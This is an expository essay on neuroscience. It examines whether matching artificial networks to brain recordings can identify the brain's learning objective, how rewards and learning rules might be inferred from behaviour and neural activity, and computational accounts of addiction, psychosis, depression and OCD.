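Triggering a dopamine burst or silencing a dendrite can show whether one signal matters for learning. But such experiments reveal little about what the cortex as a whole is learning to do, and most of them are impossible in people. Many researchers therefore work backwards from the results of learning. They train artificial networks on different objectives, measure how closely each network's internal activity matches the brain's, and infer that the brain's objective resembles that of the best-matching network.

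This inference depends on whether the available data could distinguish one objective from its rivals, a property called identifiability. If networks with very different objectives match the brain equally well, we cannot infer the brain's objective from the match.

### Scoring a network against a brain

Suppose people in a scanner listen to a story, and a language model processes the same text. Researchers usually compare the model with the brain using linear predictivity. They use most of the recordings to fit a weighted sum of the model's unit activations to the activity at each point in the brain, then measure how well this sum predicts the rest of the recordings. The main alternative is representational similarity analysis. For every pair of sentences, researchers calculate how much the brain's responses to the two sentences differ, and how much the model's do. The score is high if the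 pairs that differ most in the brain also differ most in the model.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways neuroscience might help make AI systems safer, lists successes of this approach across the cortex. For example, networks trained to recognize objects develop features that match responses in the visual areas that do the same task. Those networks learned from huge numbers of labelled photographs, which infants don't receive. Later networks trained without labels matched the same areas just as well, so two different objectives can produce equally brain-like features.

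Linear predictivity is especially poor at distinguishing between networks, because the fitted weights can compensate for differences in their units. Suppose a neuron's response to a video is 3a + m, where a indicates whether an animal is present and m is the amount of movement. A network with one unit for a and another for m can reproduce the response perfectly. So can a network whose units carry a + m and m, because 3(a + m) − 2m is also 3a + m. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) cites several studies in which networks with different internal structure had similar scores.

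In language research, the favoured objective is next-word prediction. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech*, cite findings that a language model's match to the brain depends mainly on how well it predicts words. They take this to suggest that the objective is enough to make a model converge on brain-like computations. Even if that is right, the brain might have arrived at the same computations through something other than next-word prediction.

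### Prediction and feedback in 102 language learners

Most of these comparisons involve people who mastered their language long ago. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed 102 adults who were learning Brocanto2, an artificial language with 13 words, such as "pleck" and "neep", for the pieces and moves of a board game. Nobody explained the grammar. On each trial, participants heard a phrase or sentence, saw the matching piece or move, judged whether the phrase was grammatical, and then saw a tick or a cross as feedback. Training lasted seven days, with brain scans on the first day only. On the last day, participants judged 144 new items without feedback.

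The team also trained small transformers, all with the same two-layer design, on different objectives:

- The prediction model learned to predict the next token in grammatical sentences.
- The feedback model learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical from the correct answers.
- A combined model learned both tasks.
- A reward-trained model made the same judgments as the feedback model, but learned them by reinforcement learning.

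Yang and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis to measure how much of the pattern in the scans each model explained that the others didn't. The prediction model explained the largest unique share, even though the participants were learning from ticks and crosses. It also matched brain activity better than the feedback and combined models in 8 of 12 large groups of brain regions. The reward-trained model judged about 96% of sentences correctly at its best, but its internal activity didn't significantly match the brain's.

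The prediction model lost its advantage when the team tried to forecast who would learn best. Forecasts based only on participants' early answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their scores on the new items. Adding the feedback model's brain patterns raised the correlation to 0.43, but adding the prediction model's did not improve it significantly. The difference between the two models was only just significant (p = 0.047). When the researchers used equal volumes of brain tissue for both models, the correlation for the feedback patterns was 0.35.

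Yang and colleagues conclude that prediction better explains what learners' brains have in common, while feedback better explains how learners differ. The evidence for the claim about feedback is weaker. When the team retrained the prediction model from ten random starting points, the resulting maps of matching brain areas correlated with each other at more than 0.85, compared with only 0.11 to 0.13 for the feedback model. It is therefore unclear which brain patterns belong to the feedback objective, and the better forecasts depended on those patterns. A pattern that forecasts success may also reflect something like attention rather than the signal that changes synapses.

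As the researchers point out, the models differed in more than their objectives, because the prediction model saw only grammatical sentences and the feedback model also saw ungrammatical ones. The reward-trained model received information equivalent to the feedback model's, since with only two possible answers, a cross marking one wrong also identifies the right one. These two models differed in how they used that information. If such a small difference can decide whether a model matches the brain, the reward-trained model's failure is weak evidence against learning from reward.

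The timing of the scans is a more basic limitation. The participants were native Mandarin speakers who had studied English, and the team scanned them on their first day with Brocanto2. The prediction model may have matched how experienced speakers process any sentence rather than how these participants learned a new language. Repeating the scans over the week would help separate the two.

### Whether prediction deserves the credit

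*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) tested another explanation for why language models match the brain. The models may do so because they capture many general features of language, which a good predictor happens to need. Antonello and Huth took 97 sets of features from models trained on word prediction, translation, grammatical tagging and other tasks. They scored each set against the brain activity of five people listening to English podcasts, and also measured how useful each set was for other purposes.

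| What the features were good for | Correlation with the match to the brain |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Reconstructing the other sets of features | 0.864 |
| Reconstructing the features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

The correlation for next-word prediction doesn't show that the brain's objective is to predict words. By the same reasoning, the correlation for translation would show that its objective is to translate into German, yet none of the listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth think the most likely explanation for both correlations is that features general enough for one language task tend to be useful for others.

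Mineault and colleagues report this finding as showing that a translation objective predicts brain responses as well as next-word prediction does. The original result is less direct, because it concerns correlations across 97 sets of features, and the sets that matched the brain best still came from a model trained on next-word prediction. It undermines the argument from correlation but doesn't show that the two objectives predict brain responses equally well.

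Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In the small version, the last of 12 layers was best at predicting the next word. But the ninth layer matched the brain better, and the last explained no brain activity that the ninth didn't. This is evidence against the idea that language areas mainly represent the next word. It is much weaker evidence about how those areas learn, because training on next-word prediction shaped the ninth layer as well as the last. A brain could likewise learn from its prediction errors and devote most of its activity to working out what a sentence means. Antonello and Huth consider this plausible, but say the theory is too vague until someone specifies a measurement that could refute it.

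In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in people listening to a story. Using a numerical description of each word's meaning, they could predict neural activity that occurred up to 0.8 seconds before the person heard the word. This looked like direct evidence that the brain had predicted the word.

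*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words depend on each other, so if a word is "Holmes", the one before it was probably "Sherlock". A statistical model can therefore use "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the brain isn't predicting the next word.

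To check, Schönmann and colleagues applied the same analysis to the sound of the speech, where no prediction can occur. The description of a word still predicted the sound that came before it. In naturalistic recordings it did so better for predictable words, as in the brain data. The effect remained when they left out repeated word pairs, a control Goldstein and colleagues had relied on. This method therefore can't show that the brain predicts words, though it may well do so. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the study, Antonello (2026) calls for experiments that test causes directly.

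Two other preprints from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models resemble the brain. Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) required a model's features to outperform controls, such as random features and time-shifted copies of themselves, and to pass other tests. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed. But only 35 of the 414 basic prediction scores were positive, so the analysis barely reproduced the usual match it was meant to test. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's general features predict brain responses and its idiosyncratic ones don't. This suggests the resemblance is real, but Antonello and Huth's explanation would predict the same result, so it doesn't favour any one objective.

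### Ties between visual models

Brain-Score, a public benchmark in vision research, ranks networks by how well they match brain data and behaviour. Mineault and colleagues plotted the visual scores for nine datasets and found them roughly flat over the six years to 2024. They suggest three possible reasons. The networks may be too similar, since engineers built most of them for much the same purposes. The scores may not distinguish well between objectives. Or the scores may be so noisy that small changes in method reorder the ranking.

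More recent work also suggests that the scores distinguish poorly between learning objectives. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second videos. The V-JEPA 2 family, which learns by predicting abstract representations of missing parts of a video, scored highest overall. This favours prediction only slightly, because a network trained to match pictures with captions and another trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions were also among the best. In most visual areas, several networks were effectively tied with the leader.

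The best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did, as measured by linear predictivity. Networks can presumably outperform other people's brains because their activity contains no scanner noise, not because they are more similar to the person's brain. Once networks reach the score of other people's brains, linear predictivity can't be used to rank them any further. Their scores on representational similarity analysis had not reached that level.

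Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex predicts activity in some areas of another person's brain well and in others badly, and this pattern of scores is very stable from person to person. The test checks whether a network layer produces the same pattern. Suppose the scores for three areas are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A layer that scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 matches the first area just as well, but its scores for the other two are wrong. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test, and networks that had been tied now differed sharply. The test can identify a poor model of the brain, but it can't show whether the model's objective is the cause.

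Training data can matter as much as the objective. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares models that all learned to fill in masked tokens. Those trained on protein sequences got brain scores of 0.03 or less, while the lowest score among those trained on text was 0.23. The gap is unsurprising, since a model can't learn English from proteins, but it shows why comparing objectives is only fair if the networks have the same training data. They rarely do when researchers download networks that engineers built for other purposes.

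### Inferring reward from choices

Researchers compare features with brain activity mostly to study how the cortex represents the world. To find out what an animal wants, they can start from its behaviour. They can use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward that would make a series of the animal's choices the best ones.

Suppose a mouse always chooses a tunnel that leads to food over an empty open space. Perhaps only the food is rewarding, with a value of 10. Or perhaps mice also like enclosed spaces, so the tunnel is worth 4 and the food 6.

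| Option | Total if only food is rewarding | Total if the tunnel is rewarding too |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, then food | 0 + 10 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Empty open space | 0 | 0 |
| Empty tunnel | 0 | 4 |
| Open space with a crumb worth 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both rewards explain why the mouse takes the tunnel to the food. Given a choice between an empty tunnel and a crumb in the open, however, the mouse should go for the crumb if only food is rewarding, and for the tunnel otherwise. Watching an animal in many different situations can resolve this kind of ambiguity.

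Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could help too, by letting researchers infer the reward from prediction errors in the dopamine system. In this example, an unexpected chance to enter the tunnel would produce an error of +10 under either reward. If the food were then missing, the error would be −10 if only food is rewarding, but −6 if the tunnel is too, because the mouse would already have received 4 from the tunnel. The method relies on dopamine carrying a clean reward prediction error, which recent recordings have made less certain.

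Even this test would miss some differences in what the mouse finds rewarding. If entering the tunnel were worth +4 and leaving it −4, the two would cancel on any trip that ended outside. The mouse would make the same choices and have the same prediction errors as if only food were rewarding. This kind of ambiguity rarely matters, because it doesn't change any of the choices.

A reward that changes over time is harder to infer. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, but Mineault and colleagues point out that natural rewards depend on the state of the body and the stage of life. If an algorithm didn't account for the rats' need for salt, their sudden approach to the salt lever would look inconsistent.

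All this assumes that the animal chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider agents that may not. They describe an agent by its reward R and its planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

π = p(R).

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour in pursuit of that reward. A man who keeps smoking may enjoy cigarettes and be acting sensibly, or he may want to quit and lack self-control. Watching him smoke in more places won't show which explanation is right.

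Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. The mouse's behaviour, for example, fits all of these:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the mouse does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for whatever the mouse does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
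| 0 for everything | Does what the mouse does, whatever the reward |

Once someone has written down everything the mouse does, each of these explanations takes only a few more words. A sensible explanation has to describe the mouse's tastes and its mistakes separately, which takes longer. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the mouse wants the reverse and acts against what it wants. The argument measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, so it depends somewhat on the programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to hold in any reasonable one. They conclude that an observer also needs assumptions about what the agent wants or how it makes mistakes, which observation alone can't supply.

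Their proof is about behaviour, but a neuroscientist can also look inside the planner. For example, rats will work to have their dopamine neurons stimulated, which suggests that those neurons signal something good rather than bad. This inference still assumes that rats seek out what they like, though few people would dispute that. Brain data can therefore replace doubtful assumptions with safer ones, but can't remove the need for assumptions.

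### Inferring the learning rule from changes in activity

Two networks with the same objective can learn by different rules, and the way their activity changes during training may reveal which rule each one uses. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on 1,056 training runs of simulated networks, using four rules. Two were common versions of backpropagation. The others were feedback alignment, which leaves the feedback weights random, and information alignment, which adjusts them during training.

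The researchers recorded simple statistics throughout each network's training, such as the average and spread of activity in each layer. They then trained a classifier to identify the network's learning rule from these statistics. The best classifier was rarely wrong on new networks, whereas guessing would have been right only 25% of the time. When it was wrong, it had usually confused the two versions of backpropagation. It also did well on network designs that were missing from its training data.

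Real experiments are noisier and sample few neurons, so Nayebi and colleagues added noise to the records and hid most of the units. Neurons' activity remained a more reliable guide than the strengths of their connections. They estimate that recording from several hundred neurons could be enough if the recordings are spread widely over the course of learning. Recordings concentrated in one stage of training worked less well at other stages.

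The classifier only had to distinguish four known rules, and the brain may use none of them. Nayebi and colleagues left out purely Hebbian learning and random perturbation because these train large networks poorly or not at all. They also didn't test the theories of dendritic errors or temporal derivatives. The classifier did worst when it was trained on networks that learned with labels and tested on networks that learned without them. An experimenter may therefore need a fairly good idea of the brain's objective before identifying its learning rule.

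Nayebi and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to identify the learning rule from real recordings, both from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area that responds to objects. Lim and colleagues (2015) assumed that the rule was Hebbian and worked out its details by comparing responses to new and familiar pictures. Kunin and colleagues (2020) found that they couldn't tell many kinds of rule apart using the average responses of adult monkeys passively viewing pictures. This isn't surprising, since such recordings show the result of learning rather than its course.

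Brain-computer interfaces allow a better test, because the experimenter decides how each neuron affects the outcome. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) simulates such a test. A network that learns from detailed errors has to send them back through an estimate of how its neurons control the outcome. If that estimate is wrong, the neurons' activity changes in a predictably biased direction, whereas learning from reward alone doesn't produce this bias. The method could tell the two kinds of learning apart as long as the estimate was wrong enough.

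Francioni and colleagues followed a similar strategy in living mice. They found evidence against a purely broadcast signal, but that evidence does not show which of the more detailed learning rules the cortex uses. It also has no bearing on what the cortex learns outside tasks in which an experimenter sets the target.

### Experiments that could separate the objectives

Mineault and colleagues recommend testing models on stimuli for which the models make different predictions. For example, two videos of a ball rolling behind a sofa might differ only in the ball's speed. A network trained to match videos with captions would gain little from distinguishing them, because the same caption fits both. A network trained to predict the next moment has to represent the speed to anticipate when the ball will reappear. Researchers could run thousands of videos through both networks, select those for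 which the networks' predicted brain responses differ most, and show only those to people in a scanner. In a closed-loop version, each response would determine which video comes next.

They would also need to train the networks for this purpose, all with the same design and on the same videos. Mineault and colleagues note that most comparisons use networks built for engineering and rarely combine ideas from neuroscience, such as sparse activity, local Hebbian rules and predictive coding. Without such candidates, the best-scoring objective may only be the best of a poor selection.

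Researchers could extend a study like that of Yang and colleagues by scanning participants every day and adding a pattern unrelated to the feedback. In Brocanto2, for example, "pleck" could usually come before the verb "klin", although other verbs would be just as grammatical. The brain should learn this pattern if it learns by prediction, but not if it learns only from ticks and crosses. As it learns the pattern, its response to other verbs after "pleck" should grow over the week.

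A Hebbian brain could also learn that the two words go together, so telling it apart from a predictive brain requires a causal experiment. Animals could learn a similar pattern with images or sounds. If experimenters could identify the neurons that signal prediction error, they could silence those neurons during learning and leave the ones that represent the stimuli active. Learning should stop if it depends on the error, and continue if the stimuli only need to occur together. In fruit flies, researchers have combined trained networks with causal experiments, using a complete wiring map, to trace the steps from visual input to behaviour. No such map exists for a mammal. Researchers can also seldom silence chosen neurons in people, so the objective of the human language areas will probably be harder to identify than that of a mouse's visual cortex.

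## Evidence from psychiatric patients, genetics and drugs

Illness and medication alter human learning in ways that experimenters usually can't. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and the standard drugs make up for some of the missing dopamine. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly reported in 2004 that patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and that medication reversed this. A reward prediction error theory can explain both results, since a shortage of dopamine weakens the bursts that follow good surprises and extra dopamine obscures the dips that follow bad ones.

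Many researchers suspect that addiction, psychosis, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) also involve faults in how the brain computes or uses its learning signals. Nobody has found damage in these disorders as clear as the loss of neurons in Parkinson's disease, so researchers have to infer the fault from behaviour, brain scans and responses to drugs. The main proposals make different predictions:

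| Disorder | Proposed fault | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The drug causes a prediction error that learning can't cancel | Dopamine responses to drug cues outgrow responses to cues for other rewards |
| Psychosis | Dopamine marks irrelevant events as important, or the brain gives its expectations the wrong weight | Patients learn about things that don't matter, or perceive ambiguous input abnormally |
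| Depression | Reward prediction errors are too weak | Unexpected rewards cause smaller brain responses and smaller changes in mood |
| OCD | Habits override knowledge of an action's result | Patients repeat an action after its result has lost its value |

### Addiction as an error that never reaches zero

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the error disappears once the learner fully expects the reward. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) proposes that addictive drugs prevent this, because they raise dopamine directly, however well the user expected the effect. Leaving out discounting, Redish's version of the error is

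δ = the larger of r + V(next) − V(now) + D and D,

where D is the dopamine surge that the drug itself causes. His simulations used an ordinary reward r of 1 and a D of only 0.025.

Suppose nothing of value follows the drug, so V(next) is 0, and V(now) changes by half the error each time. Once V(now) has reached 1, the drug still produces an error of 0.025, so each dose adds 0.0125 to V(now). After 40 more doses the drug seems worth 1.5, and after 80 it seems worth 2. By then, someone who would once have preferred an alternative worth 1.5 prefers the drug, although the drug's actual reward hasn't changed.

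The runaway growth depends on the rule that δ can't fall below D. If the drug instead added 0.025 to an ordinary error, V(now) would settle at 1.025, where the error is 1 − 1.025 + 0.025 = 0. The user would overrate the drug only slightly.

The model accounts for several features of addiction. People first take the drug because it is rewarding, and the compulsion builds with experience. Simulated users responded less to rising costs when the reward was a drug, and this insensitivity should increase with use. Treatment programmes that offer vouchers for abstaining should therefore work best early in an addiction. Values in the model grow without limit, which Redish thought highly unlikely in a real brain. When he reduced dopamine's effect by 1% with every dose, the values stayed finite and the behaviour was similar.

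The model also predicts that the blocking effect described earlier won't occur with drugs, because a drug produces an error even when an older cue already predicts it. But *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that other laboratories have found blocking with addictive drugs. Steinberg and colleagues did restore learning about a blocked cue with artificial dopamine bursts, but those bursts arrived exactly when the reward did, whereas a drug can raise dopamine slowly and over a longer period.

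Lehmann and colleagues tested the prediction about dopamine. They recorded from dopamine neurons in male rats that heard one tone before sucrose, another before an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and a third before nothing. The 21 neurons responded about equally to the sucrose and drug tones, even though the rats later worked harder for the drug than for sucrose.

In a second experiment, one sound meant water and another meant the same water plus remifentanil. The team recorded without giving the drug, to exclude its immediate effects. Rats with opioid experience headed for the correct feeder more readily after the drug sound. Their dopamine neurons responded slightly more to the drug sound than to the water sound, but so did those of rats that had received only saline. The opioid-exposed rats differed mainly in having stronger dopamine responses to almost everything, including the lever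 and the water. One opioid-exposed rat showed no special interest in the drug sound, and its neurons resembled those of the saline group.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that opioids make dopamine neurons generally more excitable, which strengthens responses to any important cue in the place where the animal takes the drug. Their results are good evidence against a selective runaway response to opioid cues, but weaker evidence about cocaine, on which Redish based his assumptions. The samples were small, and in the second experiment the difference between drug and water trials in responses to a light just before the reward was nearly statistically significant (p = 0.057).

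Evidence from people doesn't fit either account neatly. Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* summarizes a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction error signals than controls in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. The deficit came from a weak response to the reward they received, not from an abnormal expectation. Redish's model predicts an extra error only when someone takes the drug, so weak signals at other times don't refute it. But they are the opposite of the stronger responses in opioid-exposed rats. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that such conflicts may depend on when and where the signals are measured, and people don't expect to find drugs in a scanner.

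Causes are also hard to separate from effects in patient studies. *Learning Mechanisms in Alcohol Use Disorders*, a 2026 review, reports that people with substance use disorders learn poorly when the rewarded choice changes. Yet in adolescents aged 14, 16 and 18, performance on such tasks was unrelated to how much they drank. Years of heavy drinking may therefore cause the learning problem. Another review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, argues that explaining relapse after months or years of abstinence requires a theory of motivation as well as one of learned value.

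### Two accounts of psychosis

Psychosis involves hallucinations, such as hearing voices, and delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. In *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience* (2003), the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that dopamine normally marks events as important, and that in psychosis the brain releases it at the wrong times. A passing car then seems significant, and the person develops a delusion to explain why. Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine D2 receptors. In Kapur's account, they reduce the feeling of importance but don't remove the belief, which the person then has to work through. This would explain why delusions fade gradually during treatment and can return with much the same content after it stops.

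If dopamine misfires in this way, learning from reward should be abnormal too. *Developing algorithmic psychiatry via multi-level spanning computational models* (Halassa, Frank and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of people with chronic schizophrenia have consistently found no clear faults in dopamine-dependent learning, and instead attribute the patients' poor learning to impaired working memory in the prefrontal cortex. In a simple choice task, for instance, a patient who forgets which picture won a minute ago looks like a slow learner even if their prediction errors are normal.

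Most of these patients were taking antipsychotics, which might have normalized the striatum, so the result is weaker evidence about the start of an illness, when Kapur's theory should apply best. Murray and colleagues (2008) found abnormal midbrain responses to reward prediction errors in people with active psychosis, but their sample was very small.

The rival account concerns sensory prediction errors, so it bears more directly on the cortex. It assumes that people perceive a weighted average of what they expect and what they sense. For example, a person in a quiet room might expect no voice (a strength of 0) while a fan makes a noise that resembles a voice with a strength of 5 out of 10. If expectations have a weight of 4 and the senses a weight of 1, the perceived strength is (4 × 0 + 1 × 5) ÷ 5 = 1. If the weights are reversed, the perceived strength is 4, and the person may hear someone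 talking.

Halassa and colleagues point out that weak expectations might explain hallucinations, but delusions are very hard to change, as if expectations were too strong. They favour a hierarchical version of the theory, in which expectations are too weak in higher sensory areas and too strong in the areas above them. Patients would then experience many perceptual surprises but rarely revise the beliefs they use to explain them.

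Hallucinations could also come from expectations that are too strong. Someone who fully expects a voice (10) and hears silence (0) perceives 8 if expectations get 80% of the weight. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) repeatedly showed people a visual pattern together with a faint tone, then sometimes presented the pattern alone. People who hear voices, with or without a psychotic disorder, were more likely than others to report a tone that wasn't there. In the study's model, this happened because they gave expectations too much weight. A theory that allows expectations to be too weak or too strong at any level can fit both results. To test the hierarchical version, researchers would need to specify in advance which areas have weak expectations in a given patient, then predict that patient's errors on a new task.

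### Depression and intact prediction errors

Weak reward prediction errors could plausibly explain why depressed people often lose interest in things they used to enjoy. Several brain-scanning studies have found such weak signals, but they used learning tasks. If a patient learns less from the task, the researcher's model will misestimate the patient's expectations, and the computed errors will match the patient's brain activity poorly even if the brain's own errors are normal.

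Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors With Major Depression*, avoided this problem by using tasks that required no learning. They scanned 32 people with moderate depression and 20 controls. The patients had clear prediction error signals in the ventral striatum, which did not differ significantly from those of the controls (p = 0.36). The team also asked people to rate their happiness while they gambled for small rewards, 74 in the laboratory and 1,833 on smartphones. People with more severe symptoms had a lower baseline mood, but a better-than-expected result raised patients' happiness about as much as other people's.

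A sample of 52 can't rule out a modest difference in the brain signal, and a scan measures blood flow, not dopamine. Still, prediction errors affected patients' mood normally, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that depressed people barely respond to them. The problem could be in how patients use the errors, for example when they decide whether an activity is worth the effort.

Pike and Robinson (2022) compared how patients and controls learn in a meta-analysis of 27 articles with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of whom had depression, anxiety or both. In a conventional analysis of the published results, patients chose somewhat more randomly than controls, with a standardized difference of about 0.2. But the studies had fitted different models, so their parameters weren't strictly comparable. They therefore used each published model to simulate choices, then fitted a single model to all the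 simulated data. The difference in randomness disappeared, and patients now appeared to learn slightly faster from punishment (a difference of 0.11), while their learning from reward was almost normal (−0.02). These effects are too small to explain much of anyone's depression, and the main conclusion changed with the method of analysis.

If a dopamine drug relieves depression, that doesn't prove it corrected a learning signal. Browning and colleagues (2025) gave about 150 people with treatment-resistant depression either pramipexole, which activates dopamine receptors, or a placebo, alongside their usual antidepressant. After 12 weeks, symptoms had fallen by about 4 points more on pramipexole than on placebo, on a 27-point scale. This is a large effect, although side effects led about a fifth of the pramipexole group to stop. Pramipexole stimulates the receptors for hours at a time, so it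 can't reproduce a dopamine burst that lasts a fraction of a second. It might make patients more willing to make an effort without correcting any prediction error.

### Compulsions and habits

People with OCD may wash their hands repeatedly even though they know their hands are clean. One explanation is that habits control their behaviour even when they know the result is worthless. Researchers test for habits by teaching people to respond to a picture for points, then telling them that the response no longer earns any. A person who acts on knowledge of outcomes should stop at once.

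Gillan and colleagues (2016) tested 1,413 volunteers online for a related weakness, using a game like the macaques' two-stage task. A model-based player in this game uses knowledge of where each choice leads. Volunteers with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were less model-based, and symptoms of anxiety or depression were less strongly related to this weakness. It therefore seems to go with compulsivity across several disorders, not only OCD.

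Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a similar result in cocaine users, who kept responding for devalued outcomes more often than controls did but responded normally for outcomes that still had value. When the researchers then told everyone to respond only to the pictures that still earned a reward, the cocaine users again distinguished the two kinds of picture less well than controls did. Some of them may have had trouble remembering which pictures still earned a reward, or holding back any response at all, rather than acting out of habit. *Learning Mechanisms in Alcohol Use Disorders* raises another objection, to treating model-free play in the two-stage game as habit. Model-based and model-free play both earn rewards, so a model-free player may have chosen the easier strategy.

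The action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues measured in mice could plausibly cause compulsive habits, because it strengthens whatever an animal usually does, regardless of reward. Nobody has shown that this signal is abnormal in people with OCD. Vaghi and colleagues (2017) found a different fault when they asked patients to predict where a moving target would land. Their confidence rose and fell appropriately with the evidence, but their actions didn't match their confidence, and they moved too readily after each small error. This suggests that patients can learn correctly from errors and still fail to act on what they have learned.

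### Where genetic risk falls and where drugs act

Genetic studies can show which cells a disorder is likely to involve without relying on a learning task. They compare the DNA of thousands of people with and without the disorder, then check which types of neuron use the genes involved most. Chen and Macosko report that for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, these are consistently pyramidal neurons in the cortex and the main projection neurons of the striatum, both in Byrnes's learning subsystem. Most psychiatric drugs, however, alter signalling by dopamine, serotonin or noradrenaline, which come from the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko infer that the weakness often lies in the learning circuits and that treatment works by adjusting the signals that steer them.

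The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Antipsychotics block D2 receptors, and many of these receptors sit on the same striatal neurons that the genetic studies identify. In 2014 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium also linked schizophrenia to variation near the gene for the D2 receptor. Lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, acts largely on enzymes inside cells and doesn't fit the scheme well. Many of the risk genes are active throughout the brain, so a high ranking for cortical neurons doesn't mean the illness starts there. The genetic results make it plausible that something goes wrong in learning circuits, but they can't show whether the problem is a faulty learning signal, a faulty response to a normal signal, or something unrelated to learning.

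Chen and Macosko's best example of a treatment that reaches both subsystems is a class of diabetes and obesity drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1. They describe the drugs' "recent clinical success" against addiction. Hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have GLP-1 receptors, and experiments, many of them in rodents, suggest that the drugs act there to reduce the reward from addictive substances. The drugs also seem to act in the striatum and hippocampus to weaken craving and the influence of cues.

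Trials in people are less encouraging than that description. Chen and Macosko cite a review and one randomized trial, in which Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who weren't seeking treatment. The semaglutide group drank less in a laboratory drinking session afterwards. They also reported less craving and fewer drinks per drinking day, but not fewer drinking days.

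Two larger trials of related drugs did not show a benefit on their main outcomes. Klausen and colleagues (2022) tested exenatide for 26 weeks in 127 patients with alcohol use disorder. The drug did not significantly reduce heavy drinking days, though it did reduce the ventral striatum's response to pictures of alcohol. Lengsfeld and colleagues (2023) gave 255 smokers either dulaglutide or a placebo, on top of standard treatment. After 12 weeks, 63% of the dulaglutide group had stopped smoking, compared with 65% of the placebo group.

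Semaglutide is a different and more potent drug, so these failures don't cancel its result with alcohol. But that result came from a small, short trial, and the overall record is too weak to call a success. Exenatide changed the brain's response to alcohol cues without reliably changing drinking, so a change on a brain scan doesn't establish that a drug reduces drinking. Even a large benefit wouldn't show that GLP-1 drugs repair a learning signal, because they reduce appetite and slow stomach emptying, and people may drink less for those reasons.

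### Algorithmic psychiatry and the thalamus

Halassa and colleagues propose an "algorithmic psychiatry" that concentrates on the steps a patient's brain performs during a task, such as holding an item in memory, updating it and choosing a response. These steps aren't directly observable, so researchers would fit a model of them to each patient's behaviour. They would then use animal recordings and brain scans to look for the circuits responsible, and choose a treatment aimed at the faulty step.

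Part of their case is that existing drugs are imprecise. They describe experiments in which rewards set off waves of dopamine across the striatum of mice, and the direction of the waves depended on whether the animal controlled events. They suggest that the waves help assign credit to the right part of the striatum. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors all day could reduce symptoms, but it couldn't restore the waves' timing and direction.

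Their most developed example is the mediodorsal thalamus, which exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex and may help the brain interpret errors. Suppose a red card has won 90% of the time and then loses three times in a row. A learner that reduces the card's value by a fifth after each loss goes from 0.90 to 0.72, 0.58 and 0.46, falling below even odds only after the third loss. Given the same losses, a learner that suspects the rule has changed can switch sooner, and can return to the old values if the old rule comes back.

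Rajewski's *A 'Flight Simulator' for the Brain Reveals How We Learn* describes how Halassa's group studied this with CogLinks, a computer model built to resemble real brain circuits. When the researchers weakened the model's connection between the prefrontal cortex and the mediodorsal thalamus, it reverted to slow, habitual learning. In a companion study, a scanner recorded volunteers' brain activity as they played a game whose rules changed without warning. The mediodorsal thalamus became more active when the volunteers realized the rules had changed and adjusted their strategy.

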